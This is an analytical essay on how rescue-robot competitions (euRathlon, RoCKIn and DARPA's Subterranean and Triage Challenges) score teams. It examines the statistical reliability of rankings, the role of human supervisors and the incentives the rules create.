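Teams built up to the full mission over several days. They began with six trials, two each for land, sea and air robots. Three sub-challenges then paired land with air, land with sea and sea with air. The Grand Challenge came last and used all three kinds of robot. Sixteen teams qualified for the event, and ten of them attempted the Grand Challenge, some of them joined together so that they competed as six teams.

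This sequence can help to locate a fault. If a land robot and a marine robot can each close a valve in their own trials but fail when they must do it together, the likely cause is the timing or the exchange of information between them. But a single attempt at each stage is weak evidence of this. If each robot completes its part 80% of the time and they coordinate perfectly, a pair will still fail 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²) and a group of three 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

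Robohub's *Day Three at euRathlon 2015* (2015) reports the results of the second set of trials. The company Cobham was best at closing valves on land, and the University of Girona was best at finding a leak and closing a valve under water. ENSTA Bretagne's Team 1, from a French engineering school, came first in flying inside a building and second under water, but fifth and last of the ranked teams at closing valves on land. The team could have used these separate results to decide what to work on next, which a single overall rank would not have allowed.

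The sea trial also shows how much results depended on the team, because teams using the same model of underwater vehicle, the SPARUS II, finished in different places. Girona, which developed the vehicle, came first. AUGA and OUBOT came third and joint fourth with vehicles that the organisers had lent to less experienced entrants.

| Team | Land and air | Land and sea | Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
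| Cobham, Girona and ISEP/INESC TEC | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| ICARUS | 2nd | 2nd | joint 2nd |
| Bebot and AUV Team TomKyle | unplaced | 3rd | joint 2nd |
| ENSTA Bretagne Team 1 | unplaced | did not enter | 3rd prize |
| B.R.A.I.N. Robots and UNIFI | unplaced | 4th | no prize |
| ENSTA Bretagne Team 2 | unplaced | did not enter | no prize |

The four teams that entered the land-and-sea sub-challenge finished the Grand Challenge in the same order, apart from one tie. A random order would match this closely about one time in twelve, so the match is modest evidence that the ranking measured something stable. Robohub's announcement gives places but no points, and does not make clear how many of the three missions any team completed.

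The winning team was a partnership of three specialists, each with its own kind of robot. The separate awards for autonomy and for coordination between robots both went to another team, ICARUS, from a European research project. First place in the Grand Challenge is therefore poor evidence of who had solved the coordination problem, even though the competition was designed around cooperation. This is not necessarily a flaw, since a rescue service cares more about whether the leak stops than about how well the robots communicate.

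### Wind, murky water and different days

*Day Four at euRathlon 2015* (Robohub, 2015) reports that strong wind on the second day of the sub-challenges made flying difficult and somewhat unsafe for spectators. The judges cancelled the sea-and-air scenario and let the land and marine robots practise for the Grand Challenge instead. Teams therefore entered the full mission without a scored test of that pairing, so if a marine and an aerial robot failed to work together there, nobody could check whether they had managed it in simpler conditions.

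Weather also affects the comparison between teams when an event goes ahead. Three teams attempted the Grand Challenge on the first day and three on the second. If team A ran on the first day and team B on the second, the difference between their scores is

(a − b) + (w₁ − w₂) + chance

where a and b are the teams' abilities and w₁ and w₂ are the effects of each day's weather. On a shared indoor course the weather terms are absent. Outdoors, the organiser could remove most of their effect by having every team run on both days and averaging the results, but this would double the length of the event.

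The weather does not appear to have decided the 2015 ranking, since the winners and the third-prize team ran on the first day and the joint runners-up on the second. But with only three teams a day, even a fairly large effect could go unnoticed.

Weather can also affect marine robots. Visibility in the harbour at Piombino varied between one and two metres depending on conditions, according to the rule book for the next event, the European Robotics League's *ERL Emergency Robots* (2017). A robot that searches the bottom by camera may need about twice as many passes on a murky day. The same rules disqualified a team if its aerial robot left the permitted flight area, so a team could lose its entire run because of a strong gust.

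RoboCup Rescue's indoor lanes avoid these problems, but they leave out the wind, sand and murky water that robots face in real rescues. An outdoor event tests whether a robot can work in such conditions, but its ranking is less certain.

### The 2017 checklist

The competition returned to Piombino in September 2017 as part of the European Robotics League, which also has competitions for household and factory robots. In *euRathlon and ERL Emergency*, Winfield, Palau Franco and colleagues (2017) call it the second edition of the 2015 event, but the organisers had changed the mission and published a much more detailed scoring list.

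There were now three missing workers, and teams knew that one was indoors, one outdoors and one under water. This reduced the need to coordinate the search, because each kind of robot had its own area. To compensate, the organisers added a physical handover. The aerial robot had to drop a first-aid kit near the worker outdoors and pass another kit to the land robot, which carried it into the building. Aerial robots could no longer enter the building.

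The league took its scoring rule from RoCKIn, as Basiri, Lima and colleagues explain in *About the ERL and ERL Scoring*. Referees counted how many of the listed "achievements" a team had met, and used penalties and time only to break ties. Certain acts, such as damaging the course, disqualified a team.

For the Grand Challenge, the list had about 70 entries. Some counted several times, for instance once for each damaged section of wall, and the maximum was 98. The entries fell into five groups:

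| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 24 | reach a waypoint within 3 metres; report a damaged pipe |
| Indoors | 12 | enter the machine room; close the correct valve |
| Under water | 22 | pass through a gate without touching it; find the trapped worker |
| Cooperation | 6 | send the number of a leaking pipe; close two valves in step |
| General | 7 | send live video; deliver the data on time |

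Every achievement counted the same. Sending live video from an aerial robot was worth as much as closing two valves in sync, which required two robots to find the right valves first. The six entries for cooperation made up only about 6% of the maximum score. A team short of time could probably gain more by improving its underwater pictures than by writing software for its robots to exchange messages.

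Cooperation mattered beyond these six entries because other achievements depended on it. A land robot could deliver a first-aid kit indoors only after the handover, and it needed information from under water to choose the right valve. But the rules let operators relay this information by talking to each other. Four of the six entries rewarded messages between robots, sent directly or through a robot on the water's surface, and teams had to submit logs of these messages. A team whose operators relayed the information instead could still complete the mission and lose only a few points.

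### Autonomy as a condition

The 2017 rules counted some achievements only if the robot acted by itself, instead of applying an autonomy multiplier. For example, three of the six waypoints for land robots required autonomous navigation, and the robot had to recognise the sign on the machine room automatically. Only eight of the 36 indoor and outdoor achievements had such conditions, so a team that steered its land robot by joystick could still complete most of them.

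Marine robots had much less choice, because teleoperation led to disqualification except for safety or while a robot was working on a valve. An operator on shore could send a submerged robot only simple commands by sound, such as to go to a waypoint or abandon a task. A single run thus combined nearly full autonomy under water with ordinary remote control on land, and the total number of achievements does not separate the two.

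A team could physically intervene up to twice for a land robot and once for an aerial robot, with a penalty each time, but never for a marine robot. It could also restart its robots in one domain, such as the sea, without a penalty. If it did, it lost everything it had achieved in that domain during the run, and the clock kept running.

Penalties had little effect on the ranking because they only broke ties. The European Robotics League's *ERL Emergency Scoring and Standings 2017/2018* lists 25 team results across the Grand Challenge and the three two-domain missions, with only one tie on achievements. That tie was in the sea-and-air mission, where two teams had 16 achievements each, and Tuscany Robotics ranked higher because it had no penalties and its rival had one. In the land-and-sea mission, Bebot and AUV TomKyle, with 11 achievements and three penalties, ranked above Robdos-IMM, with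 10 achievements and no penalties, though a plant operator might well have preferred Robdos-IMM.

The rules were much harsher about valves. In 2015 a wrong valve had cost a penalty, but in 2017 closing one wrong valve under water disqualified the team. On land, it could close one wrong valve but not two. Suppose a team already has S achievements and could gain g more by closing a valve it believes is correct. If it is right with probability p, the attempt raises its expected score only if

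p > S / (S + g)

Closing the underwater valve fully and in step with the land robot earned three achievements. A team with 40 achievements therefore needed to be more than 93% sure to justify trying. This is a sensible level of caution near a reactor that needs cooling water, but the rule may make robots look less capable than they are, because a team that is 85% sure has good reason not to try.

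The best team in the 2017 Grand Challenge was again a partnership that included Girona and ISEP/INESC TEC, this time with Telerob's land robot. It reached 67 of 98 achievements, and the other four reached 33 to 46. Even if the winners earned all six cooperation points and the runners-up none, those points would account for less than a third of the 21-point gap between the two teams.

The winners did better in the full mission than in the two-domain missions. Members of the same partnership met 48% of the achievements for land and air, 38% for sea and air and 41% for land and sea, but 68% when all three kinds of robot worked together. The full mission allowed 100 minutes and the land and air mission 45, and the lists of achievements also differed. A low score in a two-domain mission therefore did not prove that the team would struggle in the full one, which limits how much a sequence of increasingly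 complex missions can reveal about faults.

### Quick verdicts and slow analysis

Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom helped to run these events, had good reason to stress the tension between scoring quickly and scoring meaningfully, because much of the evidence for what the robots achieved was in the data they recorded.

In 2017, each robot had to log its position once a second, which makes 6,000 entries in a full run. Teams also submitted maps, pictures of the objects they had found, a record of important decisions and the messages between robots. A referee watching from the shore can't see what a submerged robot has recognised, and even on land it may be unclear whether the robot or its operator chose the route.

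The organisers therefore set two deadlines. Teams handed over raw data as soon as their time was up, so that referees could check which tasks the robots had done autonomously. They then had 60 minutes to submit finished maps and other processed results. Referees rejected files in the wrong format, and delivering the data correctly counted as an achievement in the scoring. This gave teams a reason to keep good records, but it also meant that the score partly measured how well they handled files.

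Simple thresholds made many of the achievements quick to judge. The organisers knew where they had put the mannequins that represented workers, so they could check whether a team had reported a worker's position to within 5 metres. But an error of 4.9 metres counted as a success and one of 5.1 metres as a failure, and a team that was accurate to 10 centimetres gained nothing extra.

Other achievements had no such threshold. Maps had to be readable by an outsider, and a marine robot had to reconstruct the trapped worker in three dimensions, but the list did not specify how accurate the reconstruction had to be. Referees had to judge such cases largely by eye and could reasonably disagree about a blurred reconstruction. Petillot and Ferri had already argued in *Performance measures to improve evaluation of teams*, after the 2014 sea event, that fair comparison needed rigorous metrics.

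The league dealt with the conflict partly by awarding prizes at two different times. It gave the prizes for complete missions in Piombino, at the end of the event, and the prizes for particular abilities, such as mapping, six months later at a conference in Finland. The more detailed calculations therefore did not have to be rushed before the ceremony in Piombino, although most of the public had probably lost interest by the time of the conference.

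### Task benchmarks and functionality benchmarks

The separate prizes came from a distinction that Amigoni and colleagues had introduced at RoCKIn. A *task benchmark* tests a complete robot on a whole job and counts the goals it achieves. A *functionality benchmark* tests one ability, such as recognising objects, and measures performance numerically, while the organiser tries to keep the rest of the robot from affecting the result.

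Lima (2017), in *The RoCKIn Project*, uses grasping to explain why it is necessary to test both the whole job and its parts. A robot that has to drive to a table, find a cup and pick it up may fail because it stopped in the wrong place, its camera misjudged the distance, or its grip was bad. A test of the whole job can't separate these causes. Testing only the parts isn't enough either, because good parts may work badly together.

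RoCKIn's 2014 object recognition test avoided the problem by putting the robot in position before the test began. The robot then had to identify ten objects on a table. The best team classified 90% correctly, the next two 80% and 70%, and the last 30%. The top two teams were only one object apart, so even a test that isolates one skill well needs more repetitions to separate teams with similar scores.

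Computers called RefBoxes selected the objects, gave the start signal and received the robots' answers. Automatic scoring could be quick and detailed for such narrow tests. It worked less well for whole tasks, because the RefBoxes could not yet detect whether a robot had bumped into something or grasped an object correctly.

Collecting complete data was difficult even indoors. Only 52 of the 76 runs at RoCKIn in 2014 had complete records, though the share rose from 43% on the first day to 91% on the last as teams got used to the procedure. In several of the other 24 runs, the robot had failed to start, so an analysis of only the complete records could make the robots look more reliable than they were.

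The 2017 results from Piombino show what separate measurements can add. These are the top three teams in the land-and-air mission:

| Team | Achievements (of 40) | Objects recognised (of 11) | Map score (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMM and IIS Piombino CVP | 23 | 7 | 0.75 |
| Raptors | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Telerob and ISEP/INESC TEC | 19 | 9 | 0.46 |

The teams' ranking on object recognition was exactly the reverse of their ranking on the whole mission. The mission ranking would therefore mislead someone choosing software to spot damage in camera images, although neighbouring teams differed by only one object.

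The official score for object recognition combines precision, P, the share of reported objects that are correct, with recall, R, the share of the real objects that the team found:

2PR / (P + R)

Telerob and ISEP/INESC TEC made no false reports (P = 1) and found nine of the 11 objects (R = 0.82), for a score of 0.90. Every team that found any objects had perfect precision, so the ranking depended only on how many each team found.

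A more serious weakness was that the map score averaged one score for accuracy and another for the share of the ground covered. ENSTA Bretagne's map received 1 for accuracy and 0 for coverage, so it earned half the maximum. Under RoboCup Rescue's current formula, which multiplies coverage by a factor for accuracy, such a map would score zero.

In the separate underwater test, the organisers marked a plume of leaking water with five numbered buoys. Girona correctly classified four of them, more than any other team, but no team read a single number. The mission totals did not show this failure, so marine roboticists could learn more from it than from the winner's total of 67.

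The organisers in Piombino took the data for the functionality benchmarks from the missions themselves, so they isolated these abilities less carefully than RoCKIn had. A robot had to reach an object before it could recognise it. The team from ETH Zürich recognised none of the 11 objects, but it also met only four of the 40 achievements in the mission. It may have scored zero because its software was bad at recognising objects, or because its robots hardly ever got close enough to see one.

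## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge: counting objects found with one human supervisor

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge scored teams only on how many hidden objects their robots found and placed correctly on a map, whereas euRathlon's organisers judged their full mission in 2017 with a list of about 70 achievements. In DARPA's scenario, a small group of rescuers or soldiers needed to know what was inside a collapsed mine, a damaged subway or a cave before they entered it.

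The challenge lasted three years and cost $82 million, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022). Teams competed in a research mine in 2019 and an unused nuclear power plant in 2020. DARPA canceled a physical event in a cave because of the pandemic. The final, in September 2021, combined all three settings on one course in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky. DARPA's *SubT* reports eight teams with physical robots and twelve in a parallel virtual competition, including four that took part in both.

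### One point per object

Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), a team earned one point for each report that named the right type of object and gave its position to within 5 metres. The ten types included phones, backpacks, ropes, pockets of gas and mannequins representing survivors. A single 60-minute prize run decided the ranking, with 40 objects on the course and a limit of 45 reports. Ties went to the team whose last valid report had arrived earlier.

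The 5-metre limit required an accurate map, which is hard to make underground without GPS. Robots measured positions from the starting gate, so a small error in direction grew with distance. If a robot's map is rotated by an angle θ, it misplaces an object d metres from the gate by about

d × tan θ

At 300 metres, a one-degree alignment error puts an object's reported position 5.2 metres off, enough to lose the point. DARPA gave teams surveyed markers on the gate and two more between 15 and 30 metres inside, so they could align their maps over a longer distance.

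Every object, whether a survivor or a rope, was worth the same, so teams had no reason to look for people first, as a rescue service surely would. The score measured how thoroughly a team had searched the course, which is only part of what makes a rescue successful.

The limit on reports discouraged guessing. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the robots of CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency. During the prize run, the robots sent their supervisor 203 possible finds, of which 174 were false. Without a limit, the team could have forwarded all 203 and lost nothing. With the limit of 45 reports, forwarding finds unchecked would have identified only about six real objects (45 × 29/203) before the reports ran out, so someone had to sort the finds first.

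The limit was still fairly generous. A team that found 20 objects could submit 25 wrong reports, and only a team close to finding all 40 had to be right nearly every time. DARPA's server also responded to each report within a second, and a team could correct a wrong position and resubmit the report.

Learning immediately whether a report had scored helped most with objects that robots detected by radio. A phone's signal shows that the phone is nearby, but only roughly where. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, list the 34 reports sent by their team, MARBLE, from the University of Colorado. Eighteen scored, 11 were more than 5 metres off and five described objects that were not there. Ten of the 11 inaccurate reports were for phones or glowing cubes, which also sent out a radio signal. MARBLE needed eight reports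 to score three phones. Rescuers in a real mine get no such feedback, so it made the task somewhat easier than a real rescue.

Speed earned no points directly, but DARPA spread the objects out so that a team had to cover ground quickly to find most of them before time ran out. This avoided the problem of the Urban Challenge, where officials had to decide how many minutes a driving error was worth.

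A report counted only once it reached DARPA, no matter when the robot had seen the object. A robot out of radio contact could find ten objects and score no points unless it came back into range or passed its data to another robot. This suited the scenario, because rescuers can't use a picture of a survivor until they receive it.

The tie-break was cruder because it depended only on when a team made its last valid report. Rescuers would much prefer a team that found 22 objects in the first ten minutes and its 23rd at 59:30 to one that found all 23 in the last 15 minutes and finished at 59:00, but the tie-break would rank the second team higher.

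### One supervisor and no resets

A team could have five people at the entrance. One, the human supervisor, could command the robots, see their maps and pictures, and decide what to report. The other four formed a pit crew, which prepared robots, changed batteries and made repairs. The crew could check a robot's battery or network connection but could not look at maps or possible finds. They could talk freely with the supervisor, but could give advice only on what the supervisor described.

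DARPA had let teams in its Robotics Challenge use as many operators as they liked. The Subterranean Challenge allowed each team only one human supervisor, so every robot a team added left the supervisor less time for the others. Teams that wanted to use a large fleet needed robots that could work by themselves for long stretches.

Team members could not enter the course. The pit crew could repair a robot that made its own way back to the entrance, but a robot that fell inside and could not get up was out for the rest of the run. In the Robotics Challenge, a team had typically lost ten minutes when its robot fell.

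This rule affected how cautiously the robots moved. CERBERUS, an international team led by universities, used four-legged robots whose software chose paths by weighing the risk of a fall against travel time. Tranzatto and colleagues gave risk five times the weight of time, because a single failure could end a robot's mission. Even so, teams lost many robots. By the last minutes of its prize run, CSIRO had only one robot still moving.

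DARPA did not ban teleoperation, but it expected rock and distance to weaken the radio link so much that steering by hand would be impractical. One team, Coordinated Robotics, tried it anyway. It had only four months to prepare for the 2020 event in the power plant and chose to use several simple robots with very little autonomy. Kottege and colleagues recount that the operator drove the first robot in until its video began to fail, backed it up to where the signal was good and left it there as a radio relay. Each robot left this way let the next one go farther.

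This was a clever way to satisfy the rules without solving the problem DARPA was interested in, but it does not scale well. Suppose each relay adds s metres and the operator drives at v metres per second. Because only one robot can move at a time and each has to pass all the earlier ones, placing n robots takes

s × n(n + 1) / 2v

seconds. With 50 metres per relay and half a metre per second, five robots reach 250 metres in 25 minutes. Ten robots would need 92 minutes, which is longer than the whole run. Doubling the depth takes almost four times as long, so a large course with a time limit discourages the method without a rule against it.

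### The robots teams converged on

Six of the eight finalists brought legged robots. CERBERUS used four ANYmals, from the Swiss company ANYbotics, and the other five used Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Legs were useful because the course had stairs, rubble and passages only about a metre wide. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), on team CoSTAR's system, describes a similar shift towards legged robots for narrow, cluttered areas with many small steps.

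Teams also moved towards commercial robots. CSIRO began with its own six-legged design, expecting it to be steadier than a four-legged one. It dropped the design because commercial four-legged robots had received far more engineering than a research team could give its own. Six legs may still have been a good idea, since both of the team's four-legged Spot robots fell in the prize run.

Most teams extended their radio network by dropping small relays along the way, and people usually decided where to put them. CSIRO had written software to do this automatically but did not use it in the competition, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel. CERBERUS also left the decision to its supervisor, and it sent in a wheeled robot that trailed up to 300 metres of optical fibre.

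The robots still had to cope with losing contact. An ANYmal that lost its connection normally retraced its steps until it was back in range. The supervisor could instead set a time limit for it to explore out of contact before returning with what it had found. CSIRO's robots shared data whenever they met, so one could carry another's discoveries back towards the entrance.

Flying robots mattered less than one would expect from their number. MARBLE came third without any. CSIRO carried two drones on the backs of its tracked robots, but the drones found nothing in the prize run. The tracked robots could not reach the open caverns where the drones would have been useful.

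These are the four leading teams in the final:

| Team | Points (of 40) | Main robots |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | four ANYmals, drones, a wheeled robot on a cable |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | two Spots, two tracked robots, two drones |
| MARBLE | 18 | two Spots, two wheeled robots |
| Explorer | 17 | custom wheeled robots, drones, one Spot |

DARPA funded the six teams with legged robots, and the two teams without them funded themselves. We therefore can't tell from the results how much of the legged teams' advantage came from legs and how much came from money.

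### Keeping the course unfamiliar

A team that knows where the stairs and dead ends are can do well with much less capable robots. DARPA therefore announced in its rules that it would block passages, add obstacles and move objects between runs. Teams could not visit the cavern before the event or contact its owners.

The prize runs took a whole day, so the first teams could have described the course to the last. To prevent this, DARPA's *Final Event Operations Guide* (2021) required the supervisors and pit crews of the first four teams to stay in a separate building after their runs until 4 p.m. The last two teams then went into seclusion until their turn. Nobody in seclusion could have a phone or contact the rest of the team, and DARPA monitored the radio spectrum for violations. The two teams in the middle ran around the time of the changeover and did not have to be isolated.

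These measures mainly kept teams from benefiting from what other teams knew, and did less to stop a team from using what it had learned on its own earlier runs. Each team had two 30-minute preliminary runs on the days before the prize run, and *An Addendum to NeBula* reports that all the runs shared the same course. DARPA may have altered the details, but much of the layout must have stayed the same.

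CSIRO openly used the preliminary runs as reconnaissance. In each one, a Spot went into the urban section, lost contact and fell on train tracks within about ten minutes. In the prize run, the supervisor told the robots to give the area leading to the tracks a low priority. The Spot in the urban section climbed to the subway platform, came down the other side and regained radio contact about 30 minutes into the run.

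This was legitimate and reasonably fair, since DARPA had not forbidden teams to use what they learned and all the finalists had the same opportunity. But the prize run did not measure how well robots explore a place that is completely new to their supervisor. The preliminary runs came closer to that, and CSIRO found only seven of the 20 objects in one and eight in the other. Those runs lasted half as long, however, so the lower counts can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

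Practice in similar places is harder to control. Explorer, a team from nearby Pittsburgh, did best in the 2019 mine event. According to Robohub, it had regularly practised in a local tourist mine. Changing the layout of the competition mine would not have removed this advantage, and perhaps it should not be removed, since DARPA wanted robots that had learned to cope with mines in general. CSIRO found that its robots' strengths and weaknesses reflected the places where the team could test regularly.

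### A tie at 23

CERBERUS and CSIRO both scored 23 points. CSIRO submitted its last valid report with 25 seconds left. Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that CERBERUS had submitted its last one slightly earlier, so it won the tiebreak and $2 million, while CSIRO received $1 million. MARBLE came third with 18 points, and the other five teams scored 17, 13, 7, 2 and 2.

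A rough calculation shows how much of this could be luck. Suppose a team has the same probability p of scoring each of n objects, and that each success or failure is independent of the others. The standard deviation of its score, the typical distance between one run's result and the team's long-run average, is then

√(n × p × (1 − p))

For 23 objects out of 40, p is 0.575 and the standard deviation is about 3.1 points. If CERBERUS repeated its run many times under these assumptions, it would score between 20 and 26 about three quarters of the time. The order of the top two teams is therefore almost no evidence of which was better.

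The gap between 23 and 18 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Two equally good teams that each average about half the objects would finish five or more points apart by chance roughly three times in ten. A gap of 16 points, such as that between the winners and the team with 7, is far too large for chance to explain.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, because a team can't find any of the objects beyond a doorway unless a robot gets through it. MARBLE's supervisor steered one robot through a patch of fog, which led to six points. If the fog had stopped the robot, the team would probably have lost all six. If the 40 objects came in ten groups of four and a team always found or missed a whole group, the standard deviation would double to about 6 points.

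Differences in difficulty between objects have the opposite effect and lower the standard deviation. Suppose a team is certain to find 15 objects near the entrance, has no chance of finding nine others, and has an even chance of finding each of the remaining 16. Its average is still 23, but the standard deviation falls to 2. The true standard deviation for the final could be above or below 3.

Falls and blocked passages kept teams out of whole areas of the course, so a figure above 3 is more likely. Repeating the runs would have been slow, because one prize run for each of the eight teams filled a day scheduled from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. RoboCup Rescue's rule of thumb would require ten runs each, which would have taken ten such days.

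CSIRO won the preliminary round, so ranking teams by total points over all three runs would have put it ahead of CERBERUS, barring another tie. But teams that treat a run as reconnaissance may not be trying to maximise their score. CoSTAR won the challenge's second phase but finished outside the top four in the final, after pandemic restrictions kept the team away from its laboratory and robots.

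### Other ways to score the same run

In *Into the Robotic Depths*, Chung, Orekhov and Maio (2023) examined how the final would have turned out under other scoring rules. Kottege and colleagues summarise their analysis, which varied the 5-metre limit and compared teams on several other measures. CSIRO was one minute, one centimetre or one extra report away from first place. With a limit of 5.01 metres, CSIRO would apparently have won the $2 million.

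With any fixed distance limit, as in euRathlon, a single centimetre can change the score. Partial credit for near misses would make the score less sensitive to such small differences, but harder to explain to spectators and teams.

On the other measures, CSIRO had the most accurate map, the greatest map coverage, the highest share of successful reports and the most precise single report. CSIRO's own paper reports these results, but the organisers made the comparison. *Exploring the Most Sectors at the DARPA Subterranean Challenge Finals* (Cao, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) claims that Explorer, which came fourth, explored the most sectors. A mine rescue service that mainly needs a reliable map might well have chosen CSIRO, and one that wants to search every part of the mine might have chosen Explorer. DARPA required teams to send map updates at least every ten seconds but gave no points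 for them.

CSIRO's records also show why the team missed points, which its total score does not. The team scored 23 of the 40 objects and detected five more without scoring them. Its robots passed three without noticing them and never came near the other nine. Better object recognition alone could therefore have gained at most three points, while better movement and exploration might have gained nine.

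### The supervisor as help and bottleneck

Chung and colleagues concluded that the human supervisor made the missions possible but was also their weak point, because one person's attention is limited. The records of the MARBLE and CSIRO teams support both conclusions.

MARBLE designed its robots to explore without help, and its supervisor took direct control only five times after launching them, for a total of 18 minutes. Two of these interventions, in the fog and in a narrow cave corridor, led to eight of the team's 18 points. The supervisor also spotted five objects on video that the software had missed, though the eight points may include some of these. Without this help, MARBLE might have scored only about ten points.

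CSIRO's supervisor steered the Spot robots by hand for less than 2% of the run, but the robots explored entirely by their own priorities for only 10% to 14% of it. The rest of the time they mostly followed tasks, waypoints or priority areas that the supervisor had set. This is supervised autonomy, so the teleoperation figure alone makes the robots look more independent than they were.

The team relied on manual waypoints in the mine in 2019, then tried fully autonomous exploration, with no option for human input, in the power plant in 2020. For the final, it used a system in which robots chose their own tasks and the supervisor could change the priorities.

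More human control did not always help. CSIRO's tracked robots rolled over during tests in a cave in 2020, mostly because an operator had forced them to go where their software would not take them. The operator had a delayed and incomplete view of the terrain, and the software assessed it more accurately.

The supervisor's attention was the other limit. The 203 possible finds in the prize run arrived every 18 seconds on average, while the supervisor was also directing robots and trying to recover data from those that had fallen. Near the end, the team had signals from several phones and gas sources but could not work out their positions in time. Locating one more of these would have broken the tie. MARBLE sent in only four robots so that its supervisor could keep up.

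### The virtual track without a supervisor

In the virtual competition, teams submitted software that ran simulated robots with no human input at all. DARPA tested each submission on several scenarios, or virtual worlds, and repeated each one. With m scenarios and n repetitions, a team's score was

(1/m) × Σᵢ [(1/n) × Σⱼ scoreᵢⱼ]

where scoreᵢⱼ is the number of objects it found in repetition j of scenario i. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) reports eight worlds with three repetitions each, for 24 runs per team.

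The average of 24 runs over eight courses is a much more reliable measurement than one physical run. In the formula from Gläßer and colleagues, averaging divides the variance between courses by eight and the chance variance between attempts by 24. If a team finds half of the 20 objects in a typical run and the finds are independent, the standard deviation of its average is about half an object, or 2% of the maximum, compared with 8% for the physical final.

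The simulation also modelled radio communication poorly, according to CSIRO, which used simulation heavily to develop its physical robots. Another team could not train its blimp in simulation because the simulated blimp did not move like the real one. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* describes the physical track as mainly a test of whether robots could survive difficult terrain, and the virtual track as a test of planning and cooperation across large worlds.

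The physical track therefore led to tested robots, radio relays and interfaces for a single supervisor, while the virtual track led to software for coordinating a fleet without a human supervisor. Team Dynamo won the virtual track and its $750,000 prize, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*. The virtual track left later researchers less than it could have. *SubTGraph* (2026) points out that DARPA released only the competition environments and an online tool for building new ones, not a set of worlds designed for statistical testing.

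Scores from the two tracks can't be compared directly. A virtual run had 20 objects and allowed 25 reports, while the physical prize run had 40 objects. Virtual teams chose robots within a budget of 1,000 credits, with no more than five of any model, while physical teams could bring as many as they could afford. An average of 12 objects in simulation (60%) and a score of 23 in the cavern (57.5%) therefore wouldn't show that software does as well alone as with a human supervisor.

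One of the eight virtual worlds was a scan of the final's real course, which is the closest the challenge came to comparing robots with and without a supervisor. The simulated robots had no supervisor, but they also differed from the physical ones in their bodies, sensors and radios. To measure what the supervisor contributed, DARPA would have had to run the same physical robots on the same course with and without one.

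## The DARPA Triage Challenge: scoring robots together with medics

In the Subterranean Challenge, a team earned a point for marking a survivor's location on the map. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, which held yearly events from 2024 to 2026, robots also had to assess how badly each person was hurt. *Triage* means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. Jeremy Pamplin, the physician and retired army colonel who manages the programme, says in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* that today's methods are "time consuming and fragile".

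Violante (2026) points out in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that researchers cannot study real disasters as laboratory experiments. DARPA therefore staged disasters using actors and manikins with simulated injuries. Drones and ground robots had to find these casualties and report on their condition without touching them. The final version of DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) required ground robots to stay at least 2 metres away and the heaviest drones at least 10 metres.

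People could steer the robots, but only software could recognise a casualty or assess an injury. An operator could not mark a person in a picture or correct a diagnosis. This was stricter than the Subterranean Challenge, where the supervisor sorted the robots' finds. Teams also had no internet access during a run, so their software had to run on the computers they brought.

### Points for each observation in 2025

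DARPA's *Systems Competition* sets out the scoring for the second event. A run's score was the sum of correctly identified injury components minus penalties for wrong submissions. For each casualty, a team could earn:

- 5 points for the position
- 4 points each for severe bleeding and breathing distress, with 2 points off for a wrong answer
- 1 point each for pulse and breathing rate, with no penalty
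- 1 point for the state of each of four body regions, with 1 point off for a wrong answer
- 2 points for each of three signs of alertness, with 2 points off for a wrong answer

That makes 25 points. Early reports could add another eight, and teams could earn more by noticing when a casualty's condition had changed.

The penalties were too small to discourage guessing about the most urgent injuries. If software is right about severe bleeding with probability p, its answer earns on average

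4p − 2(1 − p)

The expected score is positive whenever p, the chance of a correct answer, is above one third. A coin toss between "present" and "absent" is right half the time, so it earned one point on average. DARPA also set accuracy thresholds for winning a prize, which made guessing less useful.

The simulated injuries were a bigger problem for validity. DARPA's main aim was to find *signatures* of injury, physiological signs that sensors can detect from a distance. But actors wearing stage blood are not bleeding, so their pulses do not speed up as a bleeding patient's usually would. The 2026 rules defined severe bleeding by its appearance, as flowing or pooling blood or blood on at least four regions of the body. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can spot visible wounds than that it can recognise a patient in danger.

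In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, Gaus, an engineer on the university's RoboScout team, says robots miss casualties unlike those in their training data, such as people half-buried in rubble. DARPA barred self-funded teams from collecting data on people beyond what it provided, but the teams it funded could ask for permission to do so. Coordinated Robotics, a self-funded team, still finished second in 2024 and third in 2025.

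### A different winner at night

The 2025 event had two courses, a crashed C-130 transport plane and a night ambush. Each team's total was the sum of its scores from one run on each course.

| Team | Plane crash | Night ambush | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 (1st) | 192 (4th) | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 (2nd) | 247 (3rd) | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 (4th) | 279 (1st) | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 (3rd) | 162 (6th) | 483 |
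| UAS-DTU | 109 (6th) | 278 (2nd) | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 (5th) | 181 (5th) | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 (8th) | 110 (7th) | 143 |
| Robotika | 36 (7th) | 0 | 36 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART won overall but came fourth at night. In nine of the 15 possible pairings among the top six teams, the team that did better at the plane crash did worse at night. Yet all six beat all of the bottom three on both courses. The results are therefore good evidence of which teams had a working system, but not of how those teams should be ranked.

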